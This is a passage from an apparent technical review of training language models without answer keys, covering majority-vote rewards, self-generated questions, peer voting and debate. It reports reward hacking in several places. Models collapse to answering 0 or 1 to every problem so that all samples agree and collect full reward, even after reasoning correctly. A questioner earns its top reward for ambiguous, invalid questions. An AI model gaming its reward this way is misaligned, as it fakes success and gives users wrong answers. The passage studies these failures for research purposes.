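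They tested three safeguards, and all of them worked for as long as the experiments ran:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they could choose the stopping point with answers to only 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems.
- **Storing the labels.** The untrained model voted once on each question, and training used those labels throughout. This was about as accurate as voting afresh and much more stable. Answering 1 to everything no longer pays, because it earns a reward only where the stored label happens to be 1.
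- **Using easy questions.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three full passes and reached roughly the accuracy of training with the answer key on the whole set.

The easy-question result is probably the best argument for voting. It held when the researchers chose the questions by how strongly the votes agreed, which requires no correct answers, and it held for Qwen3-14B-Base too. But the reward soon settled at around 0.9, leaving the model little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues say that collapse could still happen with more training. Early stopping is also a good practical solution, but it relies on external verification, because someone needs correct answers to know when to stop.

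Other researchers have changed the vote itself. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, penalise overconfident responses and questions where the samples agree too little. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a different paper with the same title as Wu and colleagues', weight votes by the model's confidence because plain voting tends to confirm the model's existing biases. Bai and colleagues have the model reword each question and pool the votes across the wordings. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.7%, compared with 46.0% for ordinary TTRL. Rewording should help when an answer depends on how the question is phrased, but it would probably do little for the price question, where the mistake is a misunderstanding of percentages.

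### Which models can learn from votes

Shafayat and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and only on mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared general Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math models and instruction-tuned Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems (algorithmic puzzles such as finding the largest island on a grid). They studied three kinds of weak supervision: very few training problems, partly wrong answer keys, and rewards that come from the model's own outputs.

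The voting runs used 16 responses to each of 1,024 problems for the vote and eight of those responses for the update. The researchers had first used the answer key to remove every problem that the model got right in all of 16 attempts or in none, so even these runs had some outside help.

Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B benefited from voting in both mathematics and science without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward increased. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem, and it earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

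The model's written reasoning was still good in places. On a problem about preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water, it correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. On another, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. It could still do the science, but training had taught it to ignore the result. A vote that compares only final answers can't detect this, but a critic that reads the whole response probably would.

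Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for confidence in its own words, without any vote. Training collapsed in every setting, including with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose mathematics run failed after about 200 steps.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain these collapses. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although the Llama models did noticeably worse once half were wrong. These wrong labels were fixed before training. Labels seem to be more dangerous when the policy can change them, as it can with votes. A model that always answers 0 can make the vote come out as 0, but it can't do well against a fixed list of varied answers. Shafayat and colleagues' success with stored labels fits this explanation.

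To find out why some models cope better, Rahman and colleagues trained them on eight problems with correct labels and noted when the reward first reached 99% of its maximum. In mathematics, this took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 302 steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only 55. By then, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 29.7 percentage points for Qwen and 10.8 for Llama. Llama seems to have memorised answers instead of learning how to find them. Ratings by another language model support this, because they show that Llama's reasoning often didn't justify even its correct answers.

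The researchers then gave a Llama model more training before using majority voting. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then had it imitate 43,500 worked solutions with the full reasoning included. After this, majority voting produced substantial gains where Llama had previously failed. Voting didn't help when they left the reasoning out of the worked solutions, so its success depended heavily on the model's earlier training. That training relied on external verification, because the researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers.

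### When the model also writes the questions

Voting removes the need for answers but not for questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that need too. They made two copies of the same model, a questioner and a solver, and trained them in turns. While the questioner trains, the solver stays frozen and gives M answers to each new question q. If answer a occurs nₐ times among them, the share that agree with the majority is

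$$s(q) = \frac{\max_a n_a}{M}$$

The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree (s = ½). Repetition reduces the reward by |C(q)|/B, where C(q) is the group of questions worded similarly to q and B is the number of questions in the batch. The questioner is then frozen and writes a new pool of questions. A filter keeps those with s between 0.3 and 0.8, and the solver trains on them with the majority-vote reward.

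Huang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B-Base, trained without any existing questions or answers, improved by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

But this design conflicts with the advice to use easy questions, because it rewards questions that divide the solver, and the majority answer is least trustworthy on those. The solver may also be divided because a question has no single answer, not because it is hard. For example, the questioner might ask for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. Four of eight samples assume that the rectangle is a square and answer 25, while the others choose different side lengths and answer 24, 21 or 16. Half of the answers agree, so the questioner gets the highest possible reward for uncertainty. The question passes the filter, and the solver earns a reward for assuming, without basis, that the rectangle is a square.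 R-Zero has no equivalent of the Python check in Absolute Zero, which rejected programs that crashed or gave inconsistent results.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such invalid questions become more common as training continues. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, assess 200 questions from each round. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's lead author co-wrote the study, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the results.

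The filter, which was meant to select questions of suitable difficulty, made this worse. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. That makes sense if questions with no proper answer tend to split the vote, as the rectangle question does.

The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17% to 49.10% in round three, then fell to 34.60% by round ten. The accuracy of the voted labels fell even further. Li, Huang and colleagues checked these labels against GPT-5.6-Sol's independent answers, excluding invalid questions. By round ten, the majority answer was correct on 2.06% of the valid questions. This figure counts missing answers as wrong, so some of the decline could come from responses with no readable answer, but the solver was still getting almost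 no correct labels by then.

To test whether invalid questions helped cause the decline, the researchers built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The original set also contained 507 invalid questions, while the repaired set contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed. Training on the repaired set led to a final average of 49.91%, compared with 46.54% for the original set. Training on the original set produced almost no improvement over the untrained model. Invalid questions harmed training in this experiment, but the result doesn't show that they caused the whole collapse.

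R-Zero's questions also became repetitive, and its repetition penalty mostly missed this. The penalty compares wording, so a questioner can avoid it by changing the numbers, notation or phrasing of the same exercise. Three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five. The wording comparison split the most common type into 22 separate groups, and because the penalty depends on group size, each question received only a small penalty.

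### Teaching the solver to reject bad questions

Li, Huang and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, adds two checks to the loop, one for validity and one for novelty. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to recognise invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled questions from earlier R-Zero runs as valid or invalid and answered the valid ones. The solver then trained to give either the right answer or the word INVALID, with a penalty for rejecting a valid question. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with K others from the same batch and judges whether they are really the same exercise.

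If u is the share of the solver's responses that say INVALID, the questioner's reward is

$$R(q) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} - u & \text{if } u > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ g(q)\,\min\{s(q),\, 1 - s(q)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where g is 1 if none of the K comparisons finds a match and 0 if any of them does. If seven of nine responses reject a question, for example, the questioner gets about −0.28. A question that passes both checks earns more the more evenly it divides the solver, as in R-Zero.

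The novelty check takes little compute because it compares only a few questions, yet it rejects most exercises of a common type. If a fraction p of the batch is the same type of exercise, a question of that type passes with probability about (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 8, that is 43% when p is 10%, but only 6% when p is 30%. A stricter check, with K = 16, made the questions more varied but lowered accuracy in mathematics, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

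The two methods compare as follows on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Measure | R-Zero (%) | R-Quest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions before filtering, round 1 | 76.5 | 88.0 |
| Valid questions before filtering, late rounds | 49.0 (round 10) | 94.5–97.5 (rounds 4–10) |
| Share of the five most common exercise types, round 5 | 69.0 | 24.0 |
| Correct voted labels on valid questions, round 10 | 2.06 | 54.69 |
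| Mathematics average, round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |

After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model, and it beat R-Zero's best score in every round. It also improved programming and general reasoning, although all the questions were mathematical. On OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family, its best average over five rounds was 30.69%, compared with 24.90% before training and 28.25% for R-Zero.

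Checking validity mattered more than checking novelty. The run still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, whereas removing only the novelty check led to a mild decline in accuracy, which stayed above the untrained model's. This is encouraging for peer judgement in general, because a solver that can refuse a question gives the loop information that a vote on answers doesn't.

The solver's validity judgments are still rough. On 297 held-out questions in round ten, it rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones but also, by inference from its overall figures, about 40% of the valid ones. Losing valid questions is acceptable when new ones are very easy to generate, but it would be a serious problem if questions were scarce or came from people who needed an answer.

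R-Quest also depends on outside help more than the term "self-evolution" suggests. It makes no calls to GPT-5.6-Sol once the loop begins, but a fixed share of each round's training data comes from the set that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. When the validity judge was frozen instead of trained further, R-Quest scored 49.93% on mathematics, slightly below the 50.27% it scored with no validity check. The judge apparently has to keep learning, and it learns partly from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels.

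GPT-5.6-Sol also assessed the validity of the final questions, so R-Quest's validity rates may be high partly because the solver learned that model's standards. But the benchmark scores are good evidence that R-Quest prevents the collapse for at least ten rounds, because they rely on answer keys that were never used in training. Even then, nearly half of the voted labels on valid questions were wrong.

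## When can wrong votes still teach the right thing?

After ten rounds of R-Quest, the model had improved even though nearly half of the voted labels on its valid questions were wrong. Some of its training data had better labels, but the result suggests that many wrong votes do little harm. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are correlated, because errors that several samples or models tend to make together add up, while errors in different directions can cancel out.

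### Why independent voters do better

The classic result is the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, from 1785. Suppose an odd number m of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_m(p) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

With three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. If the voters always give identical answers,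 the majority is only as accurate as a single voter, however many there are.

Samples from a language model are independent draws once the question is fixed, so the theorem applies to each question separately, not to the model's average accuracy. Two models can both average 60% but gain different amounts from voting. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over 101 samples raises its accuracy to about 98%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, its accuracy stays at 60% however many samples vote.

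Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. With two possible answers and a chance ρ of being right, the vote over m samples differs from the model's true most common answer with probability at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

For ρ = 0.6 and 301 samples, the bound is about 0.2%. For ρ = 0.4 the bound is the same, but it limits the chance that the vote is right. More samples therefore make the vote a more reliable sign of which answer the model is more likely to give, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can generally tell from the votes alone whether that answer is wrong.

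### What voting does to a single question

Training on the votes makes the problem worse because each update changes the model that casts the next votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

The case of three samples and two possible answers, which Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out, makes it easy to see why. If all three samples agree, GRPO makes no update. A two-to-one split in favour of the right answer has probability 3p²(1 − p), and a two-to-one split in favour of the wrong one has probability 3p(1 − p)². These splits change the log-odds of the right answer by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average push towards it is proportional to

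$$3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2 = 3p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below one half. A model that starts at 60% therefore tends to end at 100%, and one that starts at 40% tends to end at 0%.

An obvious remedy is to add exploration, which here means any part of the reward or loss that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much of it a single question needs. In their simplest model there are n possible answers. Answer i has probability pᵢ and earns a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees with it, while a term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. The model's raw score for answer i then changes at the rate

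$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The outcome depends on c:

| Strength of exploration | With ten answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/n | Below 0.1 | The answer that led at the start comes to dominate |
| c between the two boundaries | 0.1 to 0.278 | Depends on how strong the leader was at the start |
| c above n/(4(n − 1)) | Above 0.278 | All answers become equally likely |

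In the middle range, acting early requires a smaller c. If the leading answer starts at 30% and the other nine share the rest equally, any c above 0.233 stops it from taking over. Once it has reached 50%, c must be above 0.278.

No value of c corrects a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never reverses their order. On the earlier price question, the wrong answer, "unchanged", would stay ahead of the correct one, "4% lower", or at best tie with it. Exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but something else has to identify it.

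One experiment tested this by running TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a bonus for rare answers to encourage exploration. It used 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the untrained model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Near collapse, a group of G samples typically contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer's reward before the bonus is higher by 1, while the other answer's bonus is higher by c·log(G − 1), where c is the bonus's weight. The other answer therefore gets the higher total reward when c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of eight.

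At c = 0.6, the bonus prevented nearly all collapse in six runs. Without it, 66% to 79% of the counted problems ended with at least 95% of the answers identical. The bonus failed at the same strength when added after GRPO's division by the standard deviation instead of before, because the division had already magnified the agreement reward.

The exploration bonus had the mixed effect the theory predicts. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it, but pass@1 was only 36.5%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary TTRL and 35.4% before training. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 samples, its choice was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% for the untrained model. So for anyone with a good way to choose among samples, this label-free training lowered accuracy, with or without the bonus.

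### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The single-question argument doesn't easily explain some results. TTRL raised the accuracy of single answers well above that of the original majority vote, which shouldn't happen if training only moves the model's answers to each question towards the most common one. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward and tested it on the hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from random variation in the votes.

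Their explanation is that the model uses the same weights to answer every question. For each question in a batch, the training program computes a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights, and then applies the sum. Wilson and colleagues estimated that in batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct answers, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

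Wrong labels therefore matter mainly through their combined effect on the batch. Let G_key be the update that an answer key would produce and G_vote the update from votes. The two differ only because of questions where the vote is wrong. Some of that difference lies along the direction of G_key, and the rest is at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert E_\perp \rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{key}} \rVert}$$

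The shrinkage β is the fraction of the correct update that is lost by training on the votes, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R turns the update away from the correct direction. The cosine of the angle between the actual update and the correct one is (1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²), which equals 1 when R = 0 and β < 1.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add up. If B vectors have mean squared length s² and an average alignment ρ between pairs, then

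$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

With ρ = 0, the length of the sum grows only as the square root of B, as in a random walk. With any positive ρ, it eventually grows in proportion to B. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. Applying the formula to the εB sideways errors and to the B correct gradients, then dividing, gives Wilson and colleagues' second proposition:

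$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The subscript e refers to the errors and g to the correct gradients. If the errors are unaligned (ρₑ = 0), R goes to zero as the batch grows, no matter how many labels are wrong. If they are aligned, R never falls below ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g).

Take a batch of 256 questions with 30% wrong labels, equal gradient lengths, no shrinkage and ρ_g = 0.022. There are then 76.8 wrong labels on average, and the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.022 = 6.61. With unaligned errors, R² = 0.3/6.61, so R is about 0.21 and the update is 12 degrees off course. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is 1 + 75.8 × 0.045 = 4.41. R is then about 0.45, which puts the update 24 degrees off. Larger batches help only in the first case:

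| Questions in the batch | R with unaligned errors | R with error alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Limit for very large batches | 0 | 0.43 |

The measured value of 0.022 is for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where the vote was right. Before training, the alignment of the vote errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a purely random reward, so the mistakes on different questions had almost nothing in common.

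### Measuring the direction of an update

Wilson and colleagues compared the updates directly by computing gradients on the same responses, once with labels from votes and once with labels from the answer key. Even two answer-key updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and used the agreement between the halves' answer-key updates as a benchmark. They also estimated what the cosine between the vote and answer-key updates would be without this sampling noise. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

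| Model | Key vs key, different halves | Votes vs key, different halves | Cosine without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

This is strong evidence for the Qwen models, especially the smallest, whose 95% interval runs from 0.988 to 1.006. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the 3B model's interval goes down to 0.921, which would put the vote update about 23 degrees away from the correct direction.

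The comparison also leaves out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because the answer key gives no gradient there. A vote can still produce one, and on a question the model never solves, that gradient is entirely error. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the noise-corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors would average out in a much larger batch, but they do not fully average out in a batch of 256 questions.

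Their most convincing test kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only the pattern. Suppose each reward, 0 or 1, flips independently with probability ε. A reward r then becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the labels flipped, it should be 40% as long but point the same way. For comparison, they flipped the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the noise-corrected cosines were:

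| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When the rule flips 30% of the votes, training would on average move the model slightly away from correct answers. Misdirection alone can't cause this. A negative cosine requires β above 1, so the rule must have cancelled slightly more than the entire correct update. The second proposition doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the sideways part of the error.

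The shared rule behaves like a bias towards short answers, and any judge that consistently favors one kind of answer could cause a similar problem. An off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.982, with an interval that excluded 1, while majority voting had a cosine of 0.997 on the same responses. The gap is small for one update, but the same preference would affect every later update.

### Why the match does not last

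Training with the answer key still produced a better model. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority accuracy on MATH-500, using 64 samples per problem, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. The gains in single-sample accuracy were closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. Voting mostly taught the model to give the majority answer more reliably.

At that point, the vote and the key still produced very similar updates. The vote was right on only 35% of the questions in the batch, yet where the key gave a gradient, the vote update achieved 98% of the correct step and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. Doubling the batch didn't close the accuracy gap at step 10, so sampling noise within a batch probably isn't the cause. Instead, errors may carry over from one update to the next. Between pairs of steps, the vote errors had an average cosine of 0.030,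 compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the correct gradients. This small alignment made the errors accumulate slightly faster than a random walk. The runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues saw came hundreds of steps into training.

Ding shows how a small shared error could grow into a collapse. In this model there are N problems, each with two possible answers, and the log-odds for problem i are zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem. The parameter v moves every problem's answer the same way, like a general preference for a particular number, and λ is the strength of its effect. With learning rate η, the log-odds change on average at the rate

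$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

F is the push derived earlier for a single question, up to a constant, and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems. The first term makes the model settle on an answer to each problem separately. This is slow when N is large because each problem comes up less often in training. The second term doesn't shrink with N because every problem contributes to v.

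If half of the problems lean each way, their pushes cancel and ⟨F⟩ is zero. But suppose chance moves v slightly upwards. Problems that are still undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%, respond by pushing v further in the same direction. Problems that have already settled resist it. A larger training set keeps problems undecided for longer, so the shared drift has more time to grow. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems,

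$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where δ is the size of the initial disturbance, a is the model's initial confidence and F* is the largest value that F can take. In Ding's simulations the numerator was about 2.6. If every problem starts at 62% to 38% and λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the critical number is roughly 500. Doubling λ cuts it to about 125.

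This would explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse with 30 questions but a severe one with 17,398. Some experimental evidence also supports this explanation. When Ding trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) with vote rewards, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for using all answers equally often stopped the drift towards a single answer, but another shared direction became unstable and the model still lost accuracy.

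The results of Ding and of Wilson and colleagues are compatible because errors that cancel within one update don't necessarily cancel over a long run. Votes from the current model can amplify a bias that was almost undetectable at the start. Stored votes avoid this feedback, but the model learns more slowly from them. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses at step 20 with the untrained model's votes, those votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced only 63% of the correct update. The slower learning may still be worthwhile in a long run, given the stability Shafayat and colleagues saw with stored labels.

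### Do different models make different mistakes?

Another way to weaken the feedback is to take the votes from a different model. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, train two models with separate weights on the same unlabelled questions. Each model samples several answers to a question, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model. Response k from model A earns

$$r_A^k = \mathbb{1}[a_A^k = \hat a_B]$$

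where â_B is B's majority answer, and B learns from A's majority in the same way. With three models, each one learns from the next in a ring.

Their theory again follows one question at a time. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer it correctly. Whether A improves depends entirely on whether B's vote is usually right, and vice versa. If the models learn at the same rate, both end up always right when p_A + p_B starts above 1 and always wrong when it starts below 1. When each model trains on its own votes instead, each must start above one half to end up always right.

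On the price question, a model that is right 25% of the time would learn the wrong answer from its own votes. Pairing it with a partner that is right 80% of the time would teach it the right answer, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1 (1.05). With a partner that is right 70% of the time, the sum would be only 0.95 and both models would learn the wrong answer, although the partner would have reached 100% by training alone. Yang, Bian and colleagues emphasise the cases where pairing helps, but their theory predicts both outcomes. If sums above and below 1 were equally common among questions that divide the models, pairing would leave average accuracy unchanged.

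Wrong votes probably do less harm on real questions than the theory predicts, because the theory treats all wrong answers as the same. If B's majority answer is wrong, it harms A's training only when A sometimes gives that same answer. Otherwise, all of A's samples earn zero reward and A makes no update.

To see how often that happens, the researchers gave pairs of untrained models 500 problems from MATH. Exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of the problems in pairs from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, and on 19% to 25% in pairs from the same family, including a model paired with a second sample from itself. The researchers also measured Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models are right or wrong together only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always are. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.42 for different families and from 0.51 to 0.58 for the same family. Models from different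 families therefore make less similar errors, but their errors are far from independent because some problems are harder for every model.

The main experiments paired each of two Qwen2.5 models with a Llama model of about the same size, and trained all four on the harder part of MATH. In the full version, Co-RL+, one model in each pair also saw reworded questions. Average scores over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science were:

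| Model | Before training (%) | TTRL (%) | Co-RL+ (%) | Answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 3.0 to 7.9 points, and all four models finished 0.4 to 1.9 points ahead of versions trained with the answer key. These small leads don't establish that a peer's vote is a better training signal than the correct answer. TTRL also matched the key-trained versions on both small models, which suggests that they were not a very demanding comparison. Co-RL+ used questions reworded by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the answer-key runs did not. A fairer test would give those runs the same rewordings.

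The comparison with TTRL is more informative. Yang, Bian and colleagues matched the training budget by training both members of each pair separately with TTRL, then voted across the two models' answers. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. Co-RL training was also more stable. In the runs with the two larger models, TTRL's accuracy fell sharply late in training, and both Co-RL models finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500.

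They also added the sources of diversity one at a time. Two separately trained models from the same family ended up with the same majority answer on 79.8% of questions. Agreement fell to 68.4% when the models came from different families, and to 60.4% when the questions were also reworded. Average accuracy rose at each stage, from 47.9% for TTRL to 49.8% for Co-RL+. Across twelve runs, lower agreement went with larger gains over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88.

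A weaker partner can still help a model improve. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when it trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, and the smaller model improved too. When the 3B model served only as its teacher, the 7B model reached 55.8%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also weaker but comes from a different model family.

Choosing a partner from a different model family is only a rough way to avoid shared mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 20% for two samples from Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, a model from another developer, gave the same wrong answer on 11% of the questions they both missed, nearly the same rate as two samples from Qwen2.5-3B. Panels of judges from several families can also fail together. Measuring how often models share wrong answers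 would be a safer way to choose partners, but it requires questions with known answers.

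## Can models learn to critique one another without an answer key?

A critic can read a whole solution, while a vote compares only final answers. If models read each other's work and point out mistakes, a correct minority could persuade the rest, but a confident wrong majority could also persuade the one model that was right. Which happens more often depends on whether the models can tell a valid objection from an invalid one. With an answer key, models can learn to do this fairly well. A method called CoNL has reportedly produced large gains without a key, but it rewards whatever the group prefers, including some critiques that make answers worse.

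### What discussion adds to voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares discussion with voting at test time, without training. In the usual form of discussion, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. A vote over their last answers decides the result. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the copies don't have to defend a position or persuade a judge.

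Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. On average, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time, a simple vote over five answers was right 76.9% of the time, and the best of nine debate arrangements was right 73.8% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%, in the same order. Longer debates usually did worse than short ones. Debate had some successes, such as a small advantage over voting when Qwen answered medical questions.

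Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. An agent gives each possible answer a weight, and it picks answers with probability proportional to those weights. Let A be the total weight and p the share on the right answer. After seeing n answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If the agents who gave those answers have an average belief p̄ in the right answer, the agent's new belief p′ is on average

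$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap + n\bar p}{A + n}$$

This equals p whenever p̄ = p. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, then sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of the five are right, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the belief stays at 0.6. Five right answers would raise it to about 0.73 and five wrong ones would lower it to 0.4, but over many debates the rises and falls cancel out.

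The theorem depends on two strong assumptions: agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, and their peers are on average as likely to be right as they are. An agent that finds the error in a peer's proof and ignores that peer's answer violates the first. The theorem shows that exchanging answers isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out useful critique. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so untrained models seem to behave much as the theory assumes.

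The researchers also tested what better judgement could achieve by locking in an agent's answer for the remaining rounds whenever it was right. This raised the average for one five-round debate from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote. Some of that gain comes from giving each agent several chances to be right once. A realistic substitute, which steered agents towards the majority's answer, reached at best 76.3%, no better than voting.

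Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add critique to the same theory. After reading the discussion, an agent distributes an extra weight m according to its own assessment of the arguments, and on average β of this goes to the right answer. If each peer's answer counts for w, the expected belief becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{\delta}{A + m + wn}, \qquad \delta = \beta - mp$$

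In the example, let m = 5 and w = 1. If the agent puts 4 of the 5 extra units on the right answer, instead of the 3 that match its existing belief, then δ = 1 and its belief rises from 0.6 to 0.65. If it puts only 2 there, its belief falls to 0.55. Discussion therefore helps when reading the arguments makes the agent a better judge.

Agents that read the same material become more alike, which makes their combined vote less informative. If the correlation between N agents' answers is ρ, their vote is equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. This would explain why performance in debates often peaks after a round or two.

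### How CoNL rewards a critique

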